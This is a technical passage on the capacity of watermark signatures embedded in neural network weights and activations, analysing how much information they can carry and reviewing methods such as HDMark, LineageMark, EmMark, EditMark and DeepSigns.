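h(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

A signature bit carries one bit of information if it can be read without error, and none if reading it is no better than guessing. A signature of L bits therefore carries L·(1 − h(p)) bits of recoverable information, where p is the probability of misreading a bit and h is the binary entropy function. When the total change allowed to the weights is fixed, increasing L reduces the information each bit carries.

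For very long signatures, the two effects balance. If x is small, Q(x) is close to 1/2 − x/√(2π), so p falls short of one half by about √(S/(2πL)). And if p falls short of one half by a small amount ε, then 1 − h(p) is close to 2ε²/ln 2. Putting these together,

L × (2/ln 2) × S/(2πL) = S/(π ln 2)

This result does not depend on the length. A similar calculation for soft values starts from the capacity of a channel with Gaussian noise, ½·log₂(1 + S/L) bits per direction. Multiplying by L gives a total that approaches S/(2 ln 2) bits as L grows. Writing each bit as a plus or a minus reaches the same limit when the bits are weak.

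| Embedded length | Hard decisions, S = 1,000 | Soft values, S = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 64 bits | 64 bits |
| 256 bits | 214 bits | 232 bits |
| 1,024 bits | 371 bits | 490 bits |
| 4,096 bits | 435 bits | 645 bits |
| No limit on length | 459 bits | 721 bits |

Quadrupling the embedded length from 1,024 to 4,096 bits adds only 64 bits of information with hard decisions. The soft-value ceiling is π/2 times as high, or about 57% higher, because hard decisions discard information about how reliable each reading is. Both ceilings are proportional to S, so only a larger budget or a smaller disturbance can raise them. Both assume that the network has enough weights to keep all the directions at right angles.

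### A test on hyperdimensional classifiers

The most direct test of the law uses a hyperdimensional computing classifier, a small model meant for low-power devices. It turns each input into a hypervector, a list of typically 1,000 to 10,000 numbers. It stores one hypervector for each class, called the prototype, and assigns an input to the class whose prototype points in the most similar direction. *HDMark* (Poursiami, Tahmasivand and colleagues, 2026) writes a signature into these prototypes after training.

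Their method starts by hashing the owner's identity, which means converting it by a fixed procedure into a string of L bits. The secret key generates one carrier for each bit, a vector of D random entries that are all +1/√D or −1/√D. The owner adds the carriers together, each with a plus sign for a 1 or a minus sign for a 0, and scales the result to length 1. This is the watermark vector w. The owner then changes the prototype P_c of each class c to

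P_c + α·|P_c|·s_c·w

where |P_c| is the prototype's length, α is the strength of the signature and s_c is a secret sign for the class. Half of the classes have a plus sign and half a minus sign, or as near to half as possible. Because α is relative to the length of the prototype, every class changes by the same proportion.

The signs make the signature easier to read. Under the simplest learning rule, the part that prototypes of different classes share accounts for more than 90% of their squared length. To read the signature, the owner scales every prototype to length 1, multiplies it by its sign and averages the results. The shared part cancels, while the signature adds up because each sign times itself is 1. For each carrier, the owner then multiplies the average by the carrier, entry by entry, and takes the sign of the summed products as the bit.

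This reading requires the key but not the original model. What remains of the original prototypes after averaging, a vector called e₀, therefore acts as noise, even if nobody has touched the copy since its release. In Equation 10 of their paper, Poursiami and colleagues give the probability of reading a bit correctly as approximately

Φ( α·√D / (√L·|e₀|) )

The fixed-budget law applies here too. The squared change is α² and the noise along each carrier has variance |e₀|²/D, so their ratio S is α²D/|e₀|². The formula leaves out interference between carriers, which would add only about 1% to 2% to the noise at D = 10,000, judging by the measured error rates.

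The experiments covered four datasets (handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, spoken letters and human movements) and three learning rules. With 10,000 components and α unchanged, the share of bits read correctly fell from 99–100% for 16-bit signatures to 82–90% for 128-bit ones. Starting from the 128-bit results, the law predicts at least 99.5% at 16 bits and 90–97% at 64 bits, where the measured averages were 90–96%.

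With 64-bit signatures, increasing the number of components from 1,000 to 50,000 raised the share of correct bits from 67–74% to more than 99.6%. Across 14,400 trials covering 288 combinations of length, dimension, strength, model and dataset, the formula's predictions differed from the measured share by 0.4 percentage points on average. Poursiami and colleagues calculated |e₀| from the unsigned prototypes, so they did not fit the curve to the results.

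When each bit is read correctly 90–96% of the time, a 64-bit message is almost never recovered without error. HDMark's owner only has to recognise a known signature, and 45 matching bits are enough for that. An owner who needed to read an unknown customer number would have to use a shorter message or a stronger signature. There seems to be room for a stronger signature, because the model's accuracy changed by at most 0.05 percentage points at the original strengths, and by at most 0.04 points when Poursiami and colleagues tripled the average strength for the simplest learning rule. Tripling α multiplies S by nine. According to the law, each bit of a 64-bit signature would then be as reliable as each bit of a 7-bit signature at the original strength.

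### The same formula for images

Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images*, arrive at the same relation for marks in pictures. In their system, one neural network hides a vector of 768 numbers in an image and another recovers an approximation of it. The key is a set of directions at exact right angles, one for each bit. With the letters changed to match those used here, the probability of a correct bit is

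Φ( α · ρ/√(1 − ρ²) · √(M/L) )

Here M is the number of entries in the vector and L is the number of bits. ρ is the cosine of the angle between the hidden vector and the recovered one, so ρ²/(1 − ρ²) is the signal-to-noise ratio. α² is the share of the vector's squared length that carries the message. The owner can fill the rest with random values, which make the key harder to work out from many marked images.

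The proof follows the same steps as the derivation for weights, because the argument does not depend on what the numbers represent. The hidden vector always has length 1, so each of the L bits gets 1/L of its squared length, and the noise spreads evenly over M dimensions. A trained system may behave differently, because compressing or cropping the image changes ρ, and the formula does not include the size of that change.

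Gesny and Giboulot also checked the assumption of bell-curve noise on existing image systems. For PixelSeal, which embeds 256 bits, they used the measured strength of the bits relative to the noise to calculate an information content of 0.99 bits per embedded bit in untouched images and 0.90 after strong JPEG compression. The actual errors gave 0.96 and 0.88. For VideoSeal, the calculation was less accurate when they doubled the image's contrast, giving 0.38 against a measured 0.47.

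### Original weights as interference

In HDMark, all the errors in an untouched copy come from the original model, which the owner knows when signing and could use to decide how far to push each bit. A signature that leaves 10% of the bits wrong pushes every carrier by 1.28 standard deviations of the original sums, a squared change of 1.64 per bit, even though half of those sums are already on the correct side of zero. Moving only the others, and only as far as zero, would take an average squared change of 0.5 per bit. With the full 1.64, the owner could get every bit right with a margin of about 0.86 standard deviations, by the shortfall formula from the previous section.

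This is informed embedding, in which the owner chooses the change after looking at the existing weights. The training method of Uchida and colleagues does the same. The disadvantage is that the change required depends on the size of the original sums. If these are large, moving half of them across zero can use up the total change allowed, even when the later disturbance is so small that a much weaker signature would survive it.

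In 1983, the information theorist Max Costa proved that this cost is avoidable in principle. Costa (1983), in *Writing on dirty paper*, considered a sender whose signal is added to both an interfering signal and random noise. For a signature, the interference is the original weights, with average square σ_w², and the noise is the later disturbance. If neither the sender nor the receiver knows the interference, the capacity per weight is

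½·log₂( 1 + (P/M)/(σ_w² + σ²) )

If the sender knows it and the receiver does not, the capacity is

½·log₂( 1 + (P/M)/σ² )

The second formula does not depend on the original weights, so a reader who has never seen the unsigned model can recover as much as one who subtracts it. For example, if S = 1,000 in the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and the average square of the original weights is 1,000 times the variance of the disturbance, the whole matrix can carry about 721 bits by the second formula but less than one bit by the first.

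Subtracting known interference before sending uses far too much power, as TU Berlin's *Dirty-Paper Coding and Lattice Precoding* points out. For a model, subtraction would mean erasing the original weights along the chosen directions. Costa's method instead gives every message a large set of acceptable signals, and the sender picks one that is already close to the interference. The receiver only has to work out which set the signal came from.

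### Quantisation index modulation

Chen and Wornell (2001), in *Quantization Index Modulation*, turned this idea into a practical method for images and sound. In its simplest form, the owner marks two interleaved sets of points on the number line, one for each value of the bit:

- for a 0: …, −Δ, 0, Δ, 2Δ, …
- for a 1: …, −Δ/2, Δ/2, 3Δ/2, 5Δ/2, …

To write a bit, the owner moves the original number to the nearest point in the set for that bit. The reader finds the nearest point in either set, and the set it belongs to gives the bit. With Δ = 1 and an original value of 3.3, the owner writes a 0 by moving the number to 3 and a 1 by moving it to 3.5. The reading is correct as long as later changes shift the number by less than Δ/4, here 0.25.

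The average squared move is Δ²/12, however large the original number is. For the same squared change, quantisation tolerates a shift 0.87 times as large as a plain push would without interference. It is therefore slightly worse than a plain push if the reader can subtract the original weights, but much better if the reader cannot. When the original signal is 1,000 times as strong as the noise, Chen and Wornell calculate an advantage of 28.8 decibels, or a factor of about 750 in the signal-to-noise ratio. At that ratio of signal to noise, with S = 1,000 and 64 bits, a plain push would leave a BER of about 45%, and quantisation about 0.06%.

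Chen and Wornell also describe a refinement called distortion compensation. The owner spaces the points further apart, by a factor of 1/α, but moves the number only a fraction α of the way to the nearest one. The wider spacing gives more protection against noise, while the incomplete move adds some noise of its own. The best balance is

α = (change per bit) / (change per bit + noise variance)

where both are squared quantities. When the noise is weak, α is close to 1 and the owner moves the number almost all the way. The same value appears in Costa's proof, as *Wide spread spectrum watermarking with side information and interference cancellation* (2008) recalls. Chen and Wornell show that with suitable codes this version reaches Costa's capacity for bell-curve noise. The simple two-set version does not.

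### Dither modulation in a network's weights

Quantising single weights would make each bit depend on one small number. In spread-transform dither modulation, the owner applies the same rule to a weighted sum of many weights. If r is the sum of the weights along a direction u of length 1, and q(r) is the nearest point in the set for the desired bit, the signed weights are

w + (q(r) − r)·u

The owner changes only the sum along u and spreads the change over all the weights. Chen and Wornell explain the advantage with an example that stores one bit in two numbers. If the owner quantises each number separately, the noise must stay inside a square around the chosen point for the bit to be read safely. If the owner quantises only their sum along one direction, the noise must stay inside a strip that contains the whole square. Both methods change the numbers by the same amount on average, and the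 smallest disturbance that can cause an error is the same size, but fewer disturbances cause errors with the second method.

The narrow strips that Li and colleagues used in 2020 to get beyond two bits per weight are a version of this method. They wrote the bits during training, which moves the weights along the slope of a loss function. A rule that jumps between 0 and 1 has no useful slope, so they replaced it with a smooth wave:

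θ(x) = e^(α·sin βx) / (1 + e^(α·sin βx))

Here x is the weighted sum, and α, which has nothing to do with the earlier α, controls how steeply the wave rises. The value of β sets the width of the strips, π/β. Li and colleagues tried several widths with 1,024 bits in 576 weights, keeping α at 10:

| β | Strip width | Test error | BER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.14 | 8.68% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 0.63 | 8.10% | 3.0% |
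| 10 | 0.31 | 7.63% | 0 |
| 15 | 0.21 | 9.68% | 0 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 9.58% | 0 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 10.00% | 48.4% |
| 50 | 0.06 | 9.93% | 51.0% |

Training failed completely when the strips were about 0.1 wide or less, even though narrower strips require smaller moves and so should, in theory, always be easier to reach. It probably failed because a single training step could carry a sum across one or more whole strips. Narrow strips also make the signature easier to damage by tampering.

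At the chosen width, the network signed with dither modulation misclassified 7.63% of test images, compared with 8.90% for the sign rule at the same length and 8.73% without a signature. With 7,168 bits in three layers, the error was 8.31% for dither modulation and 9.97% for the sign rule. These differences are larger than the choice of test images would normally produce by chance, and they are consistent with dither modulation disturbing the weights less, as expected. However, they don't test Costa's result cleanly, because Li and colleagues trained the networks from scratch and so had no finished model whose weights had to stay almost unchanged. The theoretical advantage is greatest for an owner who signs a finished model and wants other people to read the signature without seeing the original.

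### Methods that fall short of capacity

A scheme that fails beyond a certain message length may have reached the limit of its method rather than the limit of the material carrying the message. *We Can Hide More Bits* (Petrov, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels can hold roughly 500,000 bits at a barely visible level of distortion, if nothing disturbs the image afterwards. Current image watermarking systems embed a few hundred. The need to survive disturbance explains part of the gap, but even when Petrov and colleagues trained the Video Seal system on a single plain grey image with no disturbance, it failed to learn to embed 1,024 bits. On the same image, a simple linear model embedded 2,048 bits and a hand-designed quantisation rule embedded 456,509.

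Petrov and colleagues then enlarged Video Seal's networks, making the one that embeds the message about 90 times bigger. The enlarged version carried 1,024 bits instead of 256 with similar image quality. It recovered 99.15% of the bits correctly on average over a range of disturbances, compared with 99.31% for the original. Gesny and Giboulot blame the design rather than the size of the networks. They recovered about 2.5 times as much information as PixelSeal by using the same architecture with a different training method.

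## Signatures written into the weights of language models

A language model has enough weights for an owner to give each signature bit a large group of its own. OPT-125M, one of Meta's smallest OPT models, has about 85 million weights in the main matrices of its layers, or 2.7 million for each bit of a 32-bit signature. OPT-1.3B has about 1.2 billion. If the owner needs only a fraction of these weights, each bit added to the message can use weights that were previously unused. Every bit then keeps the same number of weights and the same margin, so the BER stays level. When suitable weights run out, any further bits must take weights from existing groups, and the BER rises.

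LineageMark stores each bit in the signed sum of a group of weights. Zhang and colleagues built it for models that pass through several developers. Each developer fine-tunes the model (trains it further on new data) and then adds a signature with a separate key. The earlier signatures have to survive both steps.

### How LineageMark selects weights

The program first looks for directions in the model's activations that matter to its predictions but move little when something disturbs the model. It runs sample texts through the model and computes two matrices for each layer. F measures how strongly the prediction error depends on each direction. C measures how far the activations move along each direction when the program simulates damage by squeezing them into fewer dimensions, adding noise or deleting some of them. The program then solves

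F·u = λ·(C + εI)·u

where εI is a small constant term that keeps the calculation stable. For each solution u, the value λ is the direction's importance divided by its sensitivity to damage. The program keeps up to 64 directions whose λ is between 10% and 90% of the largest. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models*, use almost the same selection for a signature in activations. They explain that writing along the highest-ranked directions severely damages the model, while signatures along the lowest-ranked ones are easy to remove.

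The last step uses the chosen directions to select weights. The program scores each weight by multiplying its absolute size by a factor for its row in the matrix, which depends on how much that row contributes to the chosen directions. It then keeps the 75% of weights with the highest scores in each row. All the weights in a row share the same factor, so the factor cannot change their order. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the procedure therefore keeps the 75% of weights in each row with the largest absolute size, and would keep the same ones without analysing the directions. Preparation on OPT-1.3B takes 734 seconds, most of it spent on that analysis, while writing the signature takes 42 seconds.

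Large weights may still be good carriers, because pruning, which shrinks a model by setting some weights to zero, often removes the smallest weights first. The selection also leaves about 64 million usable weights in OPT-125M.

### How the weights vote on a bit

The program divides the message into chunks and assigns them to the model's matrices in turn, returning to the first chunk after the last. In each matrix, the key assigns every bit in the chunk a group of weights and gives each weight a plus or minus sign. The signed sum of the group is the matrix's vote on that bit.

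To write the signature, the program adjusts the weights so that every sum is at least 0.5 from zero on the correct side. Suppose a bit should be 1 and its sum is 0.1. The sum is 0.4 short, so if the group has 1,000 usable weights, each moves by 0.0004 in the direction of its sign. If the sum is already above 0.5, the weights don't change.

Larger groups are not automatically safer, because the margin stays fixed at 0.5 while the noise grows. If a disturbance adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to every weight, the noise in the sum of m weights has standard deviation σ√m. Unless the owner also raises the margin, enlarging the groups makes it easier to flip the bits whose sums had to be adjusted to reach that margin.

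To read a bit, the program uses the key to find the same groups and counts each group's vote in proportion to its size. It adds up the positive and negative sums separately, and the total that is larger in magnitude decides the bit. This is equivalent to adding all the sums together and taking the sign, so a bit's votes form one long signed sum spread over several matrices. Reading also requires the weights to be in their original positions, and somebody could move them by reordering the neurons.

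If all the matrices together provide T votes and the message has L bits, each bit gets

R = T/L

votes. Doubling the length therefore halves the votes per bit, unless the owner signs more matrices or fits more groups into each one.

### The error rate of a vote

The simplest rule gives every vote equal weight. Suppose that a disturbance makes each vote wrong with probability q, independently of the others. With an odd number of votes R, the bit is wrong when more than half of them are wrong:

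p = sum over all k > R/2 of (R choose k) · q^k · (1 − q)^(R−k)

For example, with three votes and q = 20%, the bit is wrong if two or three votes are wrong, which happens with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%, about half the error rate of a single vote. If the number of votes is even and the reader breaks ties by tossing a coin, the error rate is the same as with one fewer vote.

The next table compares counting all votes equally with LineageMark's weighting. It assumes 1,280 votes in total, q = 20%, normally distributed noise, and votes that are equally strong before the noise is added.

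| Bits | Votes per bit | BER, equal votes | Message error rate, equal votes | BER, weighted votes | Message error rate, weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 40 | 0.001% | 0.04% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 64 | 20 | 0.16% | 9.6% | 0.008% | 0.5% |
| 128 | 10 | 2.0% | 92% | 0.39% | 39% |
| 256 | 5 | 5.8% | over 99.9% | 3.0% | over 99.9% |

With equal votes, doubling the message from 32 to 64 bits raises the BER about 120-fold. Weighting the votes helps because those close to zero, which are more likely to be wrong, count for less, but it only lets the message grow to roughly twice the length before the same failure occurs.

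The weighted BER is Q(0.84·√R), since a vote that is wrong 20% of the time has a mean 0.84 standard deviations from zero. Substituting T/L for R gives the fixed-budget law from the previous section. Separate groups prevent the bits from interfering with one another, but the law still applies once the total number of votes is fixed.

### What the LineageMark tests found

In the main tests, Zhang and colleagues wrote 32-bit signatures into OPT-125M, OPT-350M and OPT-1.3B. For each model they built three chains, using medical, legal and mathematical data. The first developer in a chain signed the original model, and then three others in turn fine-tuned all its weights and added their own signatures. All the signature bits were correct at every stage.

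The nine final models held 36 signatures, or 1,152 bits, with no bit errors. If errors are independent, this result puts the true bit error rate below about 0.26% with 95% confidence. At 0.26%, a 32-bit message would still fail 8% of the time.

Stronger disturbances did cause errors. In the final OPT-1.3B model, at least 29 of the 32 bits in each signature survived quantisation to 4 bits per weight. Deleting 40% of the weights at random caused no errors, but deleting 60% left five wrong bits in one of the four signatures and one in another. A separate test of fine-tuning used learning rates far above the 0.000005 of the main tests, which made each training step larger. Six bits were wrong at a rate of 0.001 and seven at 0.01.

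All four signatures also survived five kinds of fine-tuning that need less compute. These mostly train a small number of added parameters and leave the original matrices unchanged, so they are weak tests of a signature in those matrices.

Signing barely changed the model's performance. OPT-125M's average score on three standard tests was 47.51% before signing and 47.50% after the first signature. In the medical chain, the score had fallen to 47.20% before the last signature was added and was 47.30% at the end, so fine-tuning probably caused the drop.

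Zhang and colleagues also ran two tests that stored more information in a model. In the first, they put 12 users' signatures in a single model and recovered them all. If each signature had 32 bits, as in the main tests, the model held 384 bits. In the second, they lengthened the signature to 512 bits and again read every bit correctly. For both tests, they don't say which model they used or how many trials they ran, and they don't mention any changes to the model between writing and reading. They also don't report model quality at 512 bits.

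The 512-bit result is therefore hard to interpret. Both 20 and 2,000 votes per bit can give a perfect reading, so without the number of votes, readers cannot tell how close the signature was to failing. A perfect reading is also unsurprising if nothing disturbed the model, because the program moves each sum to the correct side when it writes the signature.

A test with some errors is more useful, because it shows how close the bits are to failing. In the learning-rate test, fine-tuning at 0.0001 left three of 32 bits wrong, which corresponds to sums about 1.32 standard deviations from zero. If a 512-bit message used the same total number of votes, each bit would get a sixteenth as many, and its sum would be only a quarter as many standard deviations from zero, giving a BER of about 37%. Three errors give only a rough estimate, so the plausible range for that BER is roughly 32% to 43%. To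 keep 512 bits as reliable as 32, the owner would need 16 times as many votes in total.

### One switchable branch per bit

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Hot-Swap MarkBoard*, give each bit its own added component instead of a share of the existing weights. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two much thinner matrices to a fixed weight matrix. Each bit has its own LoRA branch, and all the branches share one of the thin matrices but have a separate second matrix.

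Training produces a marked and a clean version of every branch. In a language model, a marked branch responds to a particular trigger, such as "##", with a fixed answer, "Yes." The developer builds a customer's copy by using the marked branch wherever the customer's number has a 1 and the clean branch wherever it has a 0. This takes about 4 milliseconds and needs no further training. To read the number from the model's outputs, the developer tries each trigger and checks how often the fixed answer appears.

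The bits stay separate because a small routing network sends each trigger to its own branch. When Zhang, Fang and colleagues skipped the training step for this routing, they could still write all ten bits, but switching off any one bit made all ten fail. When they skipped the step for only three bits, only those three failed.

Signatures of 10, 16, 24 and 28 bits identified the right customer every time in tests on LLaMA-2-7B, MobileLLM-1.5B, an image classifier and an image generator. The tests generally used 1,000 copies with different random signatures. In the language models, accuracy changed by at most 0.21 percentage points, with no trend by signature length. Lengthening the signature from 10 to 28 bits increased the added parameters from 0.30% to 0.34% of LLaMA-2-7B and from 0.61% to 0.79% of MobileLLM.

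The developer can identify every customer correctly even when some bits are wrong, because the developer picks the customer whose number is the closest match. There are only 1,024 possible 10-bit numbers, so with 1,000 customers every bit has to be right. With 28 bits, the most similar number belonging to another customer typically differs in about six places, so the developer would usually find the right customer even with two wrong bits. Zhang, Fang and colleagues report that every bit was correct at 10 bits, but give only the identification rate for the longer signatures.

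After fine-tuning, more than 99% of the bits were still correct. If exactly 99% were correct and errors were independent, a 28-bit number would contain at least one error about a quarter of the time.

Branches use so few parameters that model size is unlikely to be the first limit on signature length. Longer signatures would also need more triggers, more queries and a router that can tell all the triggers apart, and nobody has tested how many triggers the router can handle. *CLMTracing* (2025), which also reads signatures from a model's outputs, covers a similar range of lengths and reports complete success with 5, 10 and 15 bits in three code-writing models.

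### One weight per bit in quantised models

*EmMark* (Zhang and Koushanfar, 2024) writes signatures into models that a company has already quantised, for instance to run on phones. The weights of these models are whole numbers, with only 16 possible values at 4 bits per weight. The owner stores each bit in a single chosen weight by adding or subtracting 1. To read the bits, the owner subtracts the original weights from the suspect copy's at those positions.

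The program looks for large weights that multiply large activations. Changing a large weight by one step makes a smaller relative difference, and a thief cannot alter many weights that multiply large activations without harming the model. The program leaves out weights already at the top or bottom of the range. It then uses the key to pick positions at random from a pool of candidates 50 or 60 times larger than needed.

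Zhang and Koushanfar wrote 300 bits into every matrix of models with 8-bit weights and 40 into every matrix of models with 4-bit weights, and read them all back correctly. OPT-2.7B has 192 of these matrices, so it carried 57,600 bits in its 8-bit version and 7,680 in its 4-bit version. The 8-bit version's perplexity went from 18.25 to 18.21, and the 4-bit version's stayed at 14.61. Putting 40 bits per matrix at random positions, rather than in selected weights, raised the 4-bit version's perplexity to 27.88.

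They then lengthened the signature in the 4-bit model from 50 to 200 bits per matrix. Every bit was still readable, but the model's quality held only up to 100 bits per matrix, or 19,200 bits in total. At that length, the signature changed about one weight in 140,000.

The readings are perfect because the owner compares whole numbers at known positions in an unchanged file. The method's capacity depends on how many weights can change before the model gets worse.

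Each bit is stored in only one weight, so changing that weight can destroy it. Zhang and Koushanfar overwrote up to 500 random weights in each matrix of the 4-bit model and could still read more than 99% of the bits. But even the smallest of these matrices has about 6.6 million weights, so 500 random changes would rarely hit the signature. Fine-tuning, however, changes all the weights. When the LineageMark team put a 32-bit EmMark signature in OPT-125M and fine-tuned the whole model once, 44% to 53% of the bits were correct, no better than guessing.

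### Bits in the choice among correct answers

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *EditMark*, store the message in the answers to questions that have many correct ones. For example, one question asks for five random whole numbers between two limits, written as an inequality with 89 solutions. The number of ordered answers is

89 × 88 × 87 × 86 × 85 = 4,980,917,040

which is slightly more than 2^32, so the model's choice of answer can carry 32 bits.

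In a smaller case, the question asks for two different numbers from 1, 2, 3 and 4, and their order matters. There are 12 possible answers, enough for three bits. To send 101, which is 5 in ordinary notation, the owner divides 5 by 3, because each first number can be followed by three others, and gets 1 with a remainder of 2. Counting from zero, position 1 in the list is the number 2. That leaves 1, 3 and 4, where position 2 is the number 4, so the model has to answer "2, 4". The reader finds the same positions, 1 and 2, and calculates 1 × 3 + 2 = 5.

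The owner edits one matrix in a middle layer so that the model gives the chosen answers. The editing method treats the matrix as a table that links each question to an answer. It restricts the changes to directions that a large sample of the model's other knowledge does not use. It edits the model up to three times, correcting the remaining errors each time. It also adds random noise while calculating the changes so that the answers survive small disturbances.

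Li, Chen and colleagues wrote 32, 64 and 128 bits into five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using one, two and four questions respectively. Every answer was correct in 20 trials per model and length. All 100 of the 128-bit messages were therefore free of errors, so the true message error rate at that length is probably below 3%. The method also succeeded every time on a model with 14 billion parameters. The model's average scores on four standard tests did not fall.

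The published success rates are measured per question, and one wrong number in an answer makes a whole block of up to 32 bits count as a failure. A 10% failure rate per question could therefore mean a bit error rate from 0.3% to about 5%. After three rounds of fine-tuning on 2,000 texts, four of the five models still answered more than 90% of the questions correctly, while Qwen-7B did noticeably worse. At exactly 90% per question, the chance of recovering all four blocks of a 128-bit message would be about 66%.

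The most informative result on message length comes from a simpler version that edits the model only once:

| Model | 32 bits | 64 bits | 128 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 100% | 82.5% | 90.0% |
| GPT-J-6B | 0% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen-7B | 100% | 90.0% | 86.2% |
| Baichuan-7B | 100% | 95.0% | 55.0% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 95.0% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Average | 79.0% | 73.5% | 61.5% |

Each figure is the share of questions answered correctly. On average, this share falls as the message gets longer, and a longer message also needs more correct answers. For LLaMA-3-8B at 128 bits, all four answers would be correct in only about 30% of messages if the errors were independent.

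Li, Chen and colleagues attribute these failures to overlap. A model stores similar questions in similar places, so writing one answer disturbs another. When they used the same wording for all four questions, even the repeated editing gave only 27.5% correct answers in LLaMA-3-8B, compared with 100% for four different wordings. A large model therefore doesn't guarantee separate carriers for this method. The owner needs questions that the model represents in different ways, and could run out of them long before running out of weights.

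### Comparing the methods

| Method | Models | Longest message | BER without disturbance | Errors after disturbance | Cost in fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineageMark | not named at 512 bits; OPT-125M to OPT-1.3B at 32 bits | 512 bits | 0 | not reported at 512 bits; up to 9.4% of bits at 32 bits after 4-bit quantisation | not reported at 512 bits; 0.01 points at 32 bits |
| Hot-Swap MarkBoard | LLaMA-2-7B, MobileLLM-1.5B | 28 bits | 0 at 10 bits; all customers identified at 28 | under 1% of bits after fine-tuning | at most 0.21 points |
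| EmMark | OPT-2.7B, 8-bit version | 57,600 bits, and more in larger models | 0 | under 1% of bits in the 4-bit version after random overwriting | none measured |
| EditMark | six models, 1.5 to 14 billion parameters | 128 bits | 0 | under 10% of questions after fine-tuning, but more for Qwen-7B | no drop in average scores |

Ranking these methods by message length would be misleading. A model owner using EmMark has the original weights and reads the message from a copy whose weights are almost all unchanged, while Hot-Swap MarkBoard and EditMark recover their messages from the model's answers alone. EmMark fails after fine-tuning, but that test is unfair because Zhang and Koushanfar designed it for quantised models, which people usually adapt by adding parameters without changing the whole-number weights. The fidelity figures come from different benchmarks, and LineageMark's are for a signature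 one-sixteenth the length of its longest.

Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Techniques for Large Language Models*, compare many watermarking methods but list their capacity only as zero-bit or multi-bit. These experiments do not supply a theory relating capacity to the number of parameters, which would be needed to predict how many bits a model can hold. The longest messages are unrelated to model size: 57,600 bits in a model of 2.7 billion parameters and 128 in one of 14 billion. LineageMark is the only one of the four with a scaling rule, R = T/L. If the number of available votes grows in proportion to the number of weights, and the change and the disturbance per weight stay the same, capacity should grow almost in proportion to model size. But Zhang and colleagues compared models of different sizes only at 32 bits, and the message was read perfectly from all of them.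 A proper test would lengthen the message in a small and a large model until errors appeared in both under the same disturbance.

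## Signatures written into activations

To put a signature in a model's activations, the owner changes the weights so that certain secret inputs produce activations that encode the bits.

Much of the work in a neural network consists of multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix of weights. If the list is k and the owner adds Δ to the matrix, the result shifts by Δk. The smallest change that produces a chosen shift δ for this input is

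Δ = δ·kᵀ / |k|²

where δ·kᵀ is a table of every number in δ multiplied by every number in k. For example, if k = (1, 2) and the owner wants to raise one output by 0.5, the change to that output's weights is (0.1, 0.2). The input (1, 2) now gives 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 more than before. The input (2, −1), which is at right angles to k, gives exactly what it gave before. But (2, 1), which points in a similar direction to k, gives 0.4 more. Bits can therefore interfere with one another if their inputs are similar.

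### Many bits in one average

*DeepSigns* (Darvish Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar, 2018) stores the signature bits in average activations. In an image classifier, pictures of the same class produce similar activations in the second-to-last layer, scattered around an average that is a list of M numbers. The owner secretly picks one or more classes and uses a random key to compute weighted sums of the numbers in their averages, as Uchida and colleagues did with averaged weights. The sign of each sum gives one bit.

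The owner writes the message by adding two terms to the training objective. The first pulls each picture's activations towards the average for its class and away from the averages for other classes. The second is the embedding loss from the earlier scheme, applied to the activation averages instead of the weights. To read the message, the owner runs a secret 1% of the training pictures through the suspect model and averages the activations for each chosen class.

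Darvish Rouhani and colleagues reported a capacity of 64 bits for a network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and 128 bits for each of two CIFAR-10 networks. Longer messages caused more bit errors and lowered accuracy. In one of the CIFAR-10 networks, a 128-bit signature survived 200 further passes through the training data without an error. The other two networks carried only four bits in the same test.

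Activations have bounded capacity, as weights do, although Darvish Rouhani and colleagues argued that activations are more flexible. An average of M activations is only M numbers, so the limit of about 2M bits applies to each class. The chosen layer of the MNIST network has 512 activations, which would allow about 1,024 bits per class. The reported 64 bits are far below this, so something other than layer width must have limited the message.

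Bellafqira and Coatrieux (2022), in *DICTION*, came closer to the limit when they tested DeepSigns with 256 bits, 128 in each of two classes. They found no errors in three networks with 512 activations in the chosen layer, but a BER of 12.5% in a fourth with 64. For that network, 128 bits per class is exactly 2M, the length at which half of all messages fit in one class and about a quarter fit in both.

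The limit is lower still in the many networks that replace negative activations with zero. An average of such activations cannot be negative, which adds M more inequalities and cuts the limit from 2M to M. Bellafqira and Coatrieux avoided this by reading the activations before the network sets the negative ones to zero.

Bellafqira and Coatrieux also found that further training left 21% to 55% of the bits wrong, whereas Darvish Rouhani and colleagues had found no errors. The two tests are not equivalent, because Bellafqira and Coatrieux used longer messages in most of the networks and started with a learning rate ten times higher. They were also promoting a rival method, which replaces the random key with a small neural network trained to output the message. That method had no errors at 256 bits in any of the four networks.

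A trained decoder makes capacity harder to judge, because it may hold part of the message itself. In *MeMark*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) built a similar decoder for a 32-bit signature. On inputs unrelated to the signature, its output still matched 57.5% of the message bits on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

### One factual prompt for each bit

In DeepSigns, all the bits in a class share one list of numbers. SEAL, a method for language models published in November 2025, gives each bit its own prompt. For a signature of L bits, the owner starts with L facts that the model already completes correctly with high confidence, such as Paris being the capital of France.

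For each bit, the owner draws two random directions in activation space, v₀ to represent a 0 and v₁ to represent a 1. In LLaMA-2-7B, each direction is a list of 4,096 numbers. The owner makes the two directions perpendicular by subtracting from v₁ its component along v₀, then scales both to length 1.

A search then finds a shift δ for the activations at the last token of the subject, here "Paris". The shift aligns these activations with the direction for the desired bit while preserving the model's answer. The search uses the model's probability for "France" and the cosine of the angle between the shifted activations and each of the 2L directions.

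Once there is a shift for every prompt, one formula gives the change to the weights:

Δ = (δ₁k₁ᵀ + … + δ_L·k_Lᵀ) · (C + k₁k₁ᵀ + … + k_L·k_Lᵀ)⁻¹

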